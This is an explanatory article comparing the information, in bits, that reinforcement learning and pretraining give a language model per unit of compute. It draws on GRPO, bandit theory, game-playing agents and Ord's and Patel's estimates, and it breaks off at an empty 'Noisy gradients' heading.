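# How much reinforcement learning teaches a language model per unit of compute, compared with pretraining

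## What do pretraining and reinforcement learning each tell a model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. To write, the model draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that developers adjust during training.

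In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text, such as web pages and books. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, and a training algorithm adjusts its weights according to the reward each attempt earns. Both methods change the same network's weights in much the same way, but they use different feedback to do it.

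### Pretraining

Suppose a model is trained on the sentence "Copper conducts electricity better than iron", with each word as one token. The model receives "Copper" and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The next token is "conducts", to which the model gave, say, 2%. For every weight, the algorithm works out whether a small increase or decrease would have raised that 2%. These directions make up the gradient, and the algorithm nudges each weight in the direction found for it.

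The same thing happens at the next word. Given "Copper conducts", the model might put 60% on "electricity", so the correction is smaller. Given everything up to "than", it has to divide the probability among iron, steel, aluminium and others, and the text shows which of them the writer chose. In practice the network computes all the predictions for a text at once, and the algorithm makes one combined adjustment for a large batch of texts, but each token still provides its own target. Nobody has to grade the predictions, because the text contains the answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on the reasoning model it then built on V3.

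Pretraining seeks the weights that make this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, y for a text, y_t for its t-th token and y_{<t} for the tokens before it. The term π_θ(y_t | y_{<t}) is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. The sum runs over the tokens of the text, and 𝔼 is the average over texts. The loss would reach zero only if the model gave every true token a probability of 1.

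Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same loss to a smaller set of chosen examples, such as maths problems with worked solutions. The problem serves as context, and the loss is summed over the tokens of the solution.

### Reinforcement learning

RL starts with a task whose result a person or program can check. One problem in DeepSeek's report asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model receives the problem without a solution to copy. It squares both sides, rearranges, reaches a fourth-degree equation, then writes "Wait, wait" and rechecks its steps. DeepSeek let an attempt run to 32,768 tokens, and to 65,536 in the last part of training. For maths problems like this one, a program then compares the final answer with the reference answer and returns 1 if they match and 0 if not. DeepSeek added a second reward for putting the attempt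 in the required format. One complete run, from prompt to reward, is called an episode or rollout.

The reward is a single 1 or 0 for the whole attempt. If the answer was right, the algorithm makes every token of the attempt a little more likely in similar circumstances, including the false start and the "wait" as well as the step that solved the problem. The reward contains no information about where the attempt went right or wrong.

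The quantity to maximise is the average reward, J. The usual family of methods, policy gradient, changes the weights in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \cdot R(y)\Big]$$

where x is the problem, y the model's attempt, R(y) the reward for that attempt and ∇_θ the gradient with respect to the weights. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, set this formula beside the next-token loss, and the resemblance is close. Both contain the log-probability of each token. In RL, however, the tokens come from the model itself, and a single number multiplies all of them. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, accordingly describe the method as guess-and-check: the model guesses, a reward function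 evaluates the guesses, and training proceeds on them with a next-token loss weighted by reward.

Such a coarse signal can still work because the algorithm averages over many attempts. Morris and colleagues explain that behaviors associated with success become slightly more likely each time, while the accidental features of individual attempts tend to cancel out.

With rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a failed attempt doesn't change the model under the basic formula, because its update is multiplied by zero. Practical versions therefore subtract a baseline from the reward. The baseline is an estimate of how well the model usually does on that problem. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm, gets its baseline from a second network, typically about as large as the model, that predicts the eventual reward from a partial attempt. This prediction is hard when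 the model may later revise or contradict what it has written.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the second network. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the group's own average serves as the baseline. Attempt i, with reward r_i in a group of G, receives the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

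in which std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. This score, the advantage, takes the place of R(y), and every token of the attempt gets the same one. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts succeed. The average is 0.25, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so the algorithm now pushes the failures down as well as the successes up. If only one of the 16 succeeds, its score rises to nearly +4. If all succeed or all fail, every reward equals the average, the advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) notes.)

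GRPO scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem, so developers often run it with many more attempts per problem than other methods use, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per problem. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the RL-only version of its reasoning model, with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per training step. Over 10,400 steps, that comes to more than five million attempts.

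### Bits, surprisal and entropy

The information in these two kinds of feedback can be measured in the same unit, the bit. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely, such as whether a fair coin lands heads. More generally, an outcome that had probability p beforehand carries −log₂ p bits of information, called its surprisal. An outcome that was certain has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds one bit.

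Entropy is the average surprisal of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If a coin lands heads seven times in ten, heads has a surprisal of 0.51 bits and tails 1.74, and the weighted average is 0.88. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero because the outcome is certain.

A multiple-choice question with four equally likely options has an entropy of 2 bits, because two well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to find the answer. If someone already gives one option a 70% chance and the others 10% each, the entropy falls to 1.36 bits because they have less left to find out.

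The pretraining loss is a sum of surprisals. In the sentence about copper, "conducts" has a probability of 2% and a surprisal of 5.6 bits, and "electricity" has a probability of 60% and a surprisal of 0.7 bits. (Training software normally uses natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.) In RL, the checked answer has two possible outcomes. Morris and colleagues point out that k attempts therefore yield at most k bits, however many tokens the model wrote.

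Surprisal depends only on probability, not usefulness, so a misspelt name in a forum comment can have a higher surprisal than the key step of a proof.

### Compute and pass rates

Developers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The totals are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. OpenAI's pretraining compute grew about a million-fold, or six orders of magnitude, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, according to the philosopher Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025).

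A FLOP tends to cost more in RL than in pretraining. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training costs, assumes that chips reach 15 to 35% of their rated speed in pretraining but 5 to 20% in RL, because RL spends much of its time generating text. At the middle of those ranges, 10²⁴ FLOP would take one Nvidia H800 chip about 1.1 million hours in pretraining and about 2.2 million in RL. RL therefore looks somewhat better per FLOP than per dollar.

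Researchers most often measure the gain from compute by the pass rate, or pass@1, which is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 problems by running its programs against a set of tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on the first attempt and 70.2% within a hundred.

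If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Codex had a pass rate of 0.17 on one published example, which gives it an 84% chance of success within ten attempts, and 0.005 on another, which gives it only a 39% chance within a hundred. The formula doesn't work with a pass rate averaged over a benchmark. Codex averaged 28.8%, and that rate on every problem would make success within a hundred attempts almost certain, but it still missed three problems in ten because its pass rate on the hardest ones was close to zero.

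When the reward is 1 or 0, the objective J that the policy gradient maximizes is the average pass@1 on the training problems. Gains on those problems are useful in practice to the extent that they carry over to new ones. During the R1-Zero training run, pass@1 on the 2024 AIME, a demanding mathematics exam for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Researchers usually plot such gains against the logarithm of compute, because progress tends to come from multiplying compute. The same amount of extra compute that matters a great deal to a small training run barely affects a large one. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern for model size: the loss was proportional to the number of parameters (weights) raised to the power −0.13. Each 10% cut in the loss thus takes about 2.2 times as many parameters. Pass rates followed an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of size, because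 they must flatten before 100%.

On a logarithmic compute axis, every tenfold increase has the same width, so the slope of a line gives the points gained per tenfold increase. The axis also obscures how quickly compute grows. Along a straight line, each equal gain in points takes several times as much compute as the one before.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the company's first reasoning model, with charts of this type. They show pass@1 on the AIME rising steadily with the logarithm of RL compute and with the logarithm of the compute the finished model uses on each answer. RL then became a large part of training, as developers used it to teach models to write long chains of reasoning before answering. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and attributes 18 months of gains to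 RL and other training after pretraining.

That change in where the compute goes raises two separate questions: how much signal RL delivers for the compute it uses, and how much that compute improves the model's capabilities. On the first, Ord writes in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that a model can learn at most one token's worth of information from each token of pretraining, but at most a single bit after thousands or even millions of tokens of RL. The second has to be measured, which Ord tries to do in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* using benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models.

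## Where did the idea that rewards carry little information come from?

The idea is about as old as game-playing programs. In the 1950s Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, doubted that a program could learn chess in any reasonable time from only the result of each game. A game involves many decisions, and a program can't tell from a win which of them deserve credit. Researchers came to call this the credit-assignment problem. Richard Friedberg encountered it at IBM in 1958 with a system meant to learn very short computer programs. Whenever a whole program worked, the system reinforced its individual instructions. The system took about a thousand times longer than picking programs at random.

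Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program could learn something at every move, without waiting for the result of the game. It compared its quick evaluation of the position with the evaluation it reached by looking several moves ahead, and adjusted its settings according to the difference.

### LeCun's cake

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, gave the argument its best-known form in a lecture at the NIPS machine learning conference in December 2016. If intelligence is a cake, LeCun said, unsupervised learning is the cake itself, supervised learning is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry. The proportions reflect how much information the machine has to predict. LeCun (2017) showed the figures again in slides the following month:

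| Part of the cake | What the machine predicts | Information per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (cherry) | A single reward number, once in a while | A few bits, for some samples |
| Supervised learning (icing) | A category or a few numbers for each input | 10 to 10,000 bits |
| Unsupervised or predictive learning (cake) | Any part of the input from any other part, such as the next frames of a video | Millions of bits |

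The last figure seems to count raw data. An uncompressed colour image of 256 by 256 pixels is about 1.6 million bits, but its surprisal under a good model is far lower because neighbouring pixels are similar. LeCun also warned that these bits are "unreliable". The gap is smaller for text. If the tokens of a 1,000-token article have an average surprisal of 2 bits, the article supplies 2,000 bits.

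LeCun added that the slide was "not a jab at RL", since the Facebook laboratory also did RL research. LeCun (2019) renamed the cake "self-supervised learning" and called the feedback in reinforcement learning "weak", but kept the estimate of a few bits for some samples.

Many RL researchers disliked the comparison. According to Synced (2019), researchers at DeepMind responded with a picture of a cake covered in cherries to argue that RL can use many reward signals. This argument doesn't challenge LeCun's estimate for a single sparse reward, only the assumption that RL has to rely on one.

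### Hinton's count of synapses

Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, had long made a related argument about the brain. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections whose strengths change as it learns, and a person lives for about 10⁹ seconds. If each synapse needs about one bit, the brain has to take in about 10⁵ bits every second. Rewards and spoken corrections provide far less information than that. Hinton concluded that the brain must get most of the information from its senses, by learning to model what they take in.

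In *What kind of a graphical model is the brain?*, Hinton (2005) extended the reasoning to evolution. Natural selection evaluates an organism by a single number, its fitness, which creates an information bottleneck. Hinton suspected that evolution had mainly contributed a learning algorithm able to use gradients. Gradients carry millions of bits a second, enough to allow more search in one lifetime than in our whole evolutionary history.

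The same limit applies to labels. Hinton (2006) pointed out in *To Recognize Shapes, First Learn to Generate Images* that a labelled example provides at most the logarithm of the number of classes, which for handwritten digits is log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. The labels on the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the standard collection, therefore provide at most 200,000 bits, while Hinton's network had about 1.7 million weights. Hinton first trained the network to model the images without labels, which the paper already calls pre-training, and then used the labels to adjust it gently. Its error rate was about 1.12%, compared with 1.6% for the best published network trained on labels alone.

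In the paper, Hinton is much more critical of trial and error. A program could change the weights at random and keep whatever helps, but it would have to test each change on many images. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, finds the effect of every weight at once, so by Hinton's comparison it is about a million times as efficient as this method for a network with a million weights. In the lecture for the 2018 Turing Award, Hinton also called learning by reward and punishment from random weights "extremely inefficient".

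This criticism applies only partly to policy gradient methods. They use backpropagation to compute how each weight affects the probability of the chosen action, so the only guess is the action itself. But the reward only measures how good that action was, not how good the alternatives would have been.

The synapse count also assumes that a network needs about as many bits as it has weights, but Hinton later described a network that learns with far fewer. In an interview published by AIhub, Hinton counted about 10 billion eye movements in a life, which leaves 10,000 synapses for each. At the same ratio, a network trained on MNIST would have half a billion weights. Hinton reports that such a network works, even though the MNIST labels supply fewer than 200,000 bits.

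### The price of seeing one outcome

Learning theory allows a cleaner comparison, because we can keep the problem the same and change only the feedback. In each of T rounds, a learner picks one of K options, each with a loss between 0 and 1 for that round. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the single option with the lowest total loss over all rounds. With full information, the learner sees every option's loss after each round, while with bandit feedback it sees only the loss of the option it picked.

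In the worst case, the best possible regret is of order

$$\sqrt{T \ln K} \ \text{ with full information, and } \ \sqrt{KT} \ \text{ with bandit feedback.}$$

With 100 options and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors, full information gives a regret of √(10,000 × 4.6), or about 215, and bandit feedback gives √1,000,000, or 1,000. Per round, the full-information learner does about 0.02 worse than the best option, and the bandit learner does 0.1 worse. To match the full-information average, the bandit learner would need about 217,000 rounds, 22 times as many.

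The difference comes from how often the learner can test each option. It takes hundreds of trials to distinguish an option that fails 50% of the time from one that fails 45% of the time. With full information, the learner tests all 100 options every round, while a bandit learner tests only one per round. The first formula includes ln K because, with more options, a mediocre one is more likely to look good for a while by luck.

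Exp3, a standard bandit algorithm, observes only the loss of the option it picks, but estimates the loss of every option. It divides the observed loss by the probability of picking that option and records zero for the others. If an option has a 1% chance of being picked and a loss of 0.5, Exp3 records 50 when it picks the option and 0 otherwise. These estimates are correct on average, but they vary so much that the algorithm needs many rounds to average out the noise. Policy gradient estimates are similarly noisy, and PPO and GRPO use baselines to reduce the noise.

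A language model chooses from perhaps 100,000 tokens, so by the same formulas, learning the next token from rewards would take about 8,700 times as many rounds as learning it with full information. But the formulas assume that trying one option teaches nothing about the others, which is false for a neural network. If each option's loss depends linearly on d features, for example, the bandit regret is of order √(dT ln K), which depends mainly on the number of features rather than the number of options. A pretrained model also starts with nearly all its probability on a few sensible tokens.

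The monograph by Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2023), *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, puts information at the centre of the theory. It asks what information an agent should seek, how it should seek it and what it should retain, and uses regret analysis to guide the answers. Its approach builds on the information ratio, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy had introduced for bandit problems. This is the square of the regret a learner expects in a round, divided by the information that round provides about which option is best. If the ratio never exceeds Γ, the expected regret over T rounds is at most

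$$\sqrt{\Gamma \cdot H \cdot T}$$

where H is the entropy of the best option's identity before learning starts. With 100 equally likely candidates, H is 6.6 bits whatever the feedback. The bound on Γ, however, is K times as high for the bandit learner, so it may pay much more regret for each bit.

Seven yes-or-no answers can identify one option in 100 if the questions are well chosen. The bandit learner needs thousands of rounds because a noisy outcome usually provides only a small fraction of a bit about which option is best. The entropy of the reward is therefore an upper limit on what the learner can learn from an attempt, and the useful information can be far less.

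### Years of play

Game-playing RL combined a scarce reward signal with enormous amounts of play. DeepMind's DQN, published in 2015, learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score. It trained on 50 million frames of each game, or about 38 days of play, while the professional games tester it was compared with had practised for about two hours. Most of these games award points often, but in *Montezuma's Revenge* the player has to get past several hazards and reach a key before scoring, and DQN's average score was zero.

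OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the team battle game *Dota 2* in April 2019, after playing about 45,000 years of the game against itself over ten months. That is roughly half a billion games at 45 minutes each. Each of the five characters makes about 20,000 moves in a game, so the final result alone would give very little feedback per move. OpenAI added rewards for intermediate gains such as gold and kills, but the system still needed this much play.

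These totals don't isolate the effect of rewards that carry little information, because both networks started from random weights and had to learn to interpret the game as well as play it.

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) found that more play brought steady gains in the two games they tested, Starpilot (a simple shooter) and Craftax (a survival game). Raw scores were hard to extrapolate, so the researchers rated the agents against each other as chess players are rated, counting the higher score on each test level as a win. Every tenfold increase in compute added 241 rating points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. On the usual chess scale, an agent with ten times the compute would win about four levels in five. The largest Craftax run used 10¹⁹ FLOP and set a record of 54% on that benchmark. The fitted rule for dividing compute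 between network size and play implies on the order of 100 billion observations for a run of that size.

Why a game like *Montezuma's Revenge* is so much harder than its neighbours is something that can be partly measured. Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, defined a task's capacity as the information that its score carries about a network's weights:

$$I(R;\Theta) = H(R) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(R \mid \Theta = \theta)\big]$$

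H(R) is the entropy of the score R across many randomly chosen networks. The second term is the entropy of the score when one network, with weights θ, plays repeatedly, averaged over the networks. Suppose the score is only a win or a loss. If half the networks always win and half always lose, the capacity is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If every network wins half its games by luck, the score still has an entropy of 1 bit, but the capacity is 1 − 1 = 0, because winning doesn't depend on the weights. If every network always loses, both terms are zero, so the score again carries no information about the weights.

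To estimate the quantity, the researchers ran many untrained networks for several episodes each and sorted the scores into bins. A variant replaces the score with the chance that an episode counts as optimal. On toy and simulated-robot tasks, both measures, especially the variant, correlated more closely with the final performance of RL algorithms than the alternatives the researchers tried. The measures also helped the researchers choose reward designs without a full training run. Both measures come from untrained networks, though, and a pretrained model would produce a very different spread of scores.

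### More signal from the same play

DeepMind's UNREAL agent, released in November 2016, weeks before LeCun's lecture, took the approach his cake analogy suggests. Besides maximising its score, it used the same experience to learn auxiliary tasks, which were to change the image as much as possible in each part of the screen and to predict from recent frames whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. These tasks gave the network something to learn even when it scored no points. On a set of three-dimensional maze games, it learned about ten times faster on average than DeepMind's previous best agent. EfficientZero, from 2021, combined look-ahead search with predicting its own internal representation of the next frame. After two hours of play per game, its median score on 26 Atari games was above the human level.

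Hindsight experience replay, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2017, lets an agent learn from failed attempts. Pieter Abbeel, one of its inventors, presented it at that year's NIPS conference alongside DeepMind's cherry-covered cake. According to Synced, the method treats whatever happened as the goal. If a robot arm was supposed to push a puck to one spot but pushed it to another, the algorithm stores the attempt a second time with the spot the puck reached as the goal. The stored attempt counts as a success, and the robot learns how to push the puck there.

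The simplest example in "Hindsight Experience Replay" is a row of n switches that the agent must set to a given pattern, flipping one at a time, with a reward only for the exact pattern. With 40 switches there are about 10¹² patterns. If the agent ends at a random one, the reward's entropy is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ bits, but the pattern it ends on carries 40 bits. A standard algorithm solved the task with up to 13 switches, and with hindsight relabelling it solved it with 50. The method needs tasks in which any outcome could have been the goal, so it suits robot arms better than mathematical proofs.

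DeepMind's Go programs changed the source of the training signal. The original AlphaGo (2016) first trained a network to imitate expert players, then improved it by policy gradient over about 1.3 million games. Every move in a game received the same reward, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation-only network.

AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, used no human games and no policy gradient. At each position it ran a search of 1,600 simulated lines of play, using its network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. The search visits promising moves more often, and the share of visits to each move became the network's training target:

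$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

Here z is the result of the game and v is the network's prediction of it. π_a is the share of the search's visits that went to move a, and p_a is the probability the network gave that move. (A further term, omitted here, keeps the weights small.) The second part is the next-token loss with the search's distribution in place of the true token. As in Samuel's checkers program, looking ahead provided a correction at every move. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

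Suppose the network gives the search's preferred move a probability of 25% on average. Each position then supplies about 2 bits, so a 200-move game supplies about 400, while the result supplies one. But the search also runs the network up to 320,000 times in such a game, or up to 800 times per bit. Playing the game without search would take 200 runs and yield one bit. By this rough count, search provides several hundred times more signal per game but about a quarter as much per unit of compute. The count ignores that the search's bits are about particular moves, while the result is one bit about all 200 moves together. Search can produce such targets in Go because the rules let a program work out exactly what position follows from any move and who has won at the end.

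## How many bits can one reinforcement learning episode deliver?

An episode that ends in a pass or a fail delivers at most one bit, and often much less. Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates the number of bits for both reinforcement learning and pretraining.

### What a token is worth in pretraining

GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens. If all of them were equally likely, learning the next one would provide log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits. For GPT-3, with about 50,000 tokens, the figure is 15.6 bits. Ord uses 16 bits as the ceiling. A network with random weights starts near this ceiling because it gives every token roughly the same probability.

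Early in training, a network learns that some tokens are far more common than others, which lowers the entropy of the next token to about 11 bits. After trillions of tokens, a model can predict most of what comes next from the text before it, and Ord puts the remaining surprisal at about 3 bits per token. He applies that figure to most of the training period as well as to its end, so by his estimate most pretraining compute goes into tokens that provide about 3 bits each.

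Ord checked this figure against the size of GPT-4, which he takes to have about 10¹² weights and about 10¹³ tokens of training data. At 32 bits per weight, the weights occupy about 3 × 10¹³ bits, or 3 bits per token. The close match surprised him, because a model would need that much capacity only if it learned everything in the signal. He guesses that waste in learning and waste in storage roughly cancel out.

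A network stores much less in each weight than the 32 bits of memory the weight can take up on a chip. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the capacity by training small GPT-style networks on random strings. Random strings contain no patterns, so a network can predict them better than chance only by memorising them, and its total improvement over chance, in bits, is the amount it has stored. As the researchers enlarged the dataset, this total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li found lower capacities of 2 bits per weight when a network saw each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times.

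At 1 to 3.6 bits per weight, GPT-4 could hold only 0.1 to 0.36 bits per token of training data, assuming that a result from networks with a few million weights holds for a trillion. We therefore can't use the model's size to confirm that it kept 3 bits from each token. But Ord's argument requires much less than that. A tenth of a bit per token would be 1,000 times the most RL can provide per token when an episode runs to 10,000 tokens.

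### One verdict for the whole attempt

AI companies seldom publish the length of their RL episodes, so Ord estimated it from public figures. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each AIME problem, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. He took 10,000 tokens as a reasonable figure for the first generation of reasoning models. An episode of that length delivers at most 0.0001 bits per token.

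For agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, Ord started from a test by METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. METR let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, including the text it read, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guessed that about a million of those tokens were the model's own output. An episode with a million output tokens yields at most a millionth of a bit per token.

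| Episode length (tokens) | Most bits per token in RL | Pretraining advantage at 3 bits per token | Pretraining advantage at 16 bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 3,000 times | 16,000 times |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 30,000 times | 160,000 times |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 3 million times | 16 million times |

Ord rounds the loss of information to a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines of fine-tuning that uses less compute, gives a factor of roughly 1,000 for episodes of thousands of tokens.

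*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes an agent that learned everyday tasks in simulated apps from the final outcome alone. It wrote 10,979 tokens per episode on average, after a prompt of 2,417. Over 259,200 episodes, the model processed 3.47 billion tokens, or about 13,400 per outcome. If each outcome provided one bit, pretraining on the same number of tokens at 3 bits per token would have provided about 40,000 times as much information.

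At the long end of the range, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *QwenGyre*, trained Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 to build whole software repositories from written specifications. Each attempt took about 700,000 tokens and received one score. That is close to Ord's guess of a million, but the figures aren't quite comparable. The 700,000 includes the text an agent reads as well as the text it writes, and the scores give partial credit, so one score can carry more than one bit.

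An agent can read far more tokens than it writes. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a search agent whose episodes grew from 53,700 tokens at the start of RL to 62,000 at the end. The agent wrote only 9,100 to 10,100 of those tokens, and nearly all the rest was output from its tools. A pass-or-fail verdict on a 62,000-token episode gives at most one bit for about 10,000 tokens written and 62,000 processed.

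Generating text is slower than reading it, because a chip can read a known text in parallel but has to generate new text one token at a time. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) counts this as a second inefficiency of RL, on top of the lack of bits. The difference in FLOP alone is modest. Pretraining runs the network forward on a token and then backward to get the gradient. RL does the same after an extra forward run to generate the token. If the backward run takes twice as much compute as the forward one, the usual rule of thumb, RL uses about a third more FLOP per token than pretraining, which hardly matters beside a factor of 30,000.

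An episode can also be longer than the text a model can take in at once. Cursor, the company behind an AI coding tool, trains its model to summarise its work when space runs out and continue from the summary. Cursor applies one final reward to every token in the episode, including the summaries.

### Why an update carries at most one bit

A pass/fail verdict on a model's attempt supplies at most one bit, even though the resulting RL update changes billions of weights, each by its own amount. Once the model has finished the attempt, and before anyone checks it, the training algorithm could already compute both the update it will make if the attempt passes and the one it will make if the attempt fails. Neither update depends on the correct answer. The verdict only determines which of the two the algorithm applies, and a choice between two options carries at most one bit.

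The formal version uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. Let S be the hidden answer, Y the attempt, R the verdict and U the update that the algorithm computes from Y and R. The current weights count as known, so nothing the model has already learned enters the sum. Then

$$I(S;U) \;\le\; I(S;\,Y,R) \;=\; I(S;Y) + I(S;R \mid Y) \;=\; H(R \mid Y) \;\le\; H(R) \;\le\; 1$$

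The first inequality holds because a calculation can't add information about S that its inputs lack. The next step splits the information into what the attempt reveals about the answer and what the verdict adds. The model wrote the attempt without seeing the answer, so I(S; Y) is zero. A grader that makes no random errors always returns the same verdict for the same attempt and answer, so the information the verdict adds equals H(R | Y), the uncertainty about the verdict once the attempt is known. This can't exceed the verdict's entropy, which is at most 1 bit for a pass-or-fail result.

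The middle term is often well below the last. If an attempt breaks off mid-sentence without giving an answer, anyone who has read it can predict the verdict, so the verdict provides no information. An unreliable grader further reduces the information an episode delivers, because some of the uncertainty in its verdicts is about its own mistakes.

The proof's assumption that I(S; Y) is zero fails for agents, because a compiler's error message or a web page reveals something about the task during the attempt. The one-bit limit then covers only the verdict. Standard training makes little use of this information. Wang and colleagues, for example, keep tool results as context but never train the model to predict them, so the results influence the update only through what the model wrote in response.

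### How the pass rate changes the count

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that the length of episodes is only half of the problem, and split the comparison into two factors:

$$\frac{\text{bits}}{\text{FLOP}} = \frac{\text{samples}}{\text{FLOP}} \times \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{sample}}$$

Long episodes reduce the samples per FLOP. The bits per sample depend on the pass rate. Patel's simplest case is a task whose answer is a single token, to which the model gives probability p. Supervised learning shows the model the right token, which has a surprisal of −log₂ p. RL reveals only whether the model's guess was right, and the entropy of that verdict is

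$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Pass rate p | Supervised learning, −log₂ p (bits) | RL, H(p) (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.011 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 0.081 |

At a pass rate of 0.001, a success has a surprisal of almost 10 bits, which makes it as informative as being given the right answer. But it happens only once in a thousand attempts, so it adds just 0.010 bits to the average per attempt. Each of the 999 failures has a surprisal of 0.0014 bits, because failure is so likely. A thousand attempts together supply about 11 bits, roughly what one worked example would have given. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successes doesn't reduce the number of attempts, since the model still needs about a thousand to find each success.

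RL seems to overtake supervised learning in the last row of the table only because the row compares different averages. −log₂ p covers only the case in which the model's favoured token is right, while H(p) covers both outcomes. Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the right token is drawn with those same chances. Seeing the right token supplies 1.49 bits on average, while guessing according to the same probabilities and being told "right" or "wrong" supplies 0.91. The right token determines the verdict on every guess, so supervised learning never supplies less on average. The two are equal when there are only two possible answers, because "wrong" then identifies the other one.

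Patel's main chart plots the two curves against the logarithm of the pass rate, which makes RL look much worse. On an ordinary axis, H(p) is above half a bit for pass rates from 11% to 89%, or 78% of the width. On a logarithmic axis that starts at 1 in 100,000, the chance of guessing a token at random, the same range covers only 18%. Patel justified the logarithmic axis by the power laws that relate a model's performance to compute. He reasoned that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of compute, so equal widths on the axis represent equal compute.

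Under a power law, each tenfold rise in pass rate instead multiplies the compute by the same factor. If that factor is ten, going from a 10% pass rate to 100% uses nine-tenths of all the compute, and RL delivers the most bits over most of that range. Real pass rates also flatten as they approach 100%, as Codex's did, so the last stretch takes even more compute. The chart therefore exaggerates how much of a model's training falls where RL supplies almost nothing. It is still accurate for a single hard task, because a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts gets about 0.0015 bits from each attempt, however it reached that pass rate.

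Long episodes and low pass rates both reduce the information per token, and the two effects multiply. An episode of 10,000 tokens with a 1% pass rate offers about 8 millionths of a bit per token, roughly 370,000 times less than pretraining at 3 bits per token.

Making tasks easier increases the bits per episode only until the pass rate reaches 50%. Ord notes that an episode can deliver a full bit only at that rate, which is a problem for developers who want a reliable model. A task with a 99% pass rate supplies no more bits per attempt than one with a 1% pass rate, and at 99.9% an attempt supplies only 0.011 bits. Short tasks with high pass rates can still supply more bits per token. A 2,000-token task that the model gets right 95% of the time offers almost three times as many bits per token as a 20,000-token task at 50%. A developer who only maximised bits per token could therefore end up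 training the model on tasks it nearly always gets right.

### Noisy gradients

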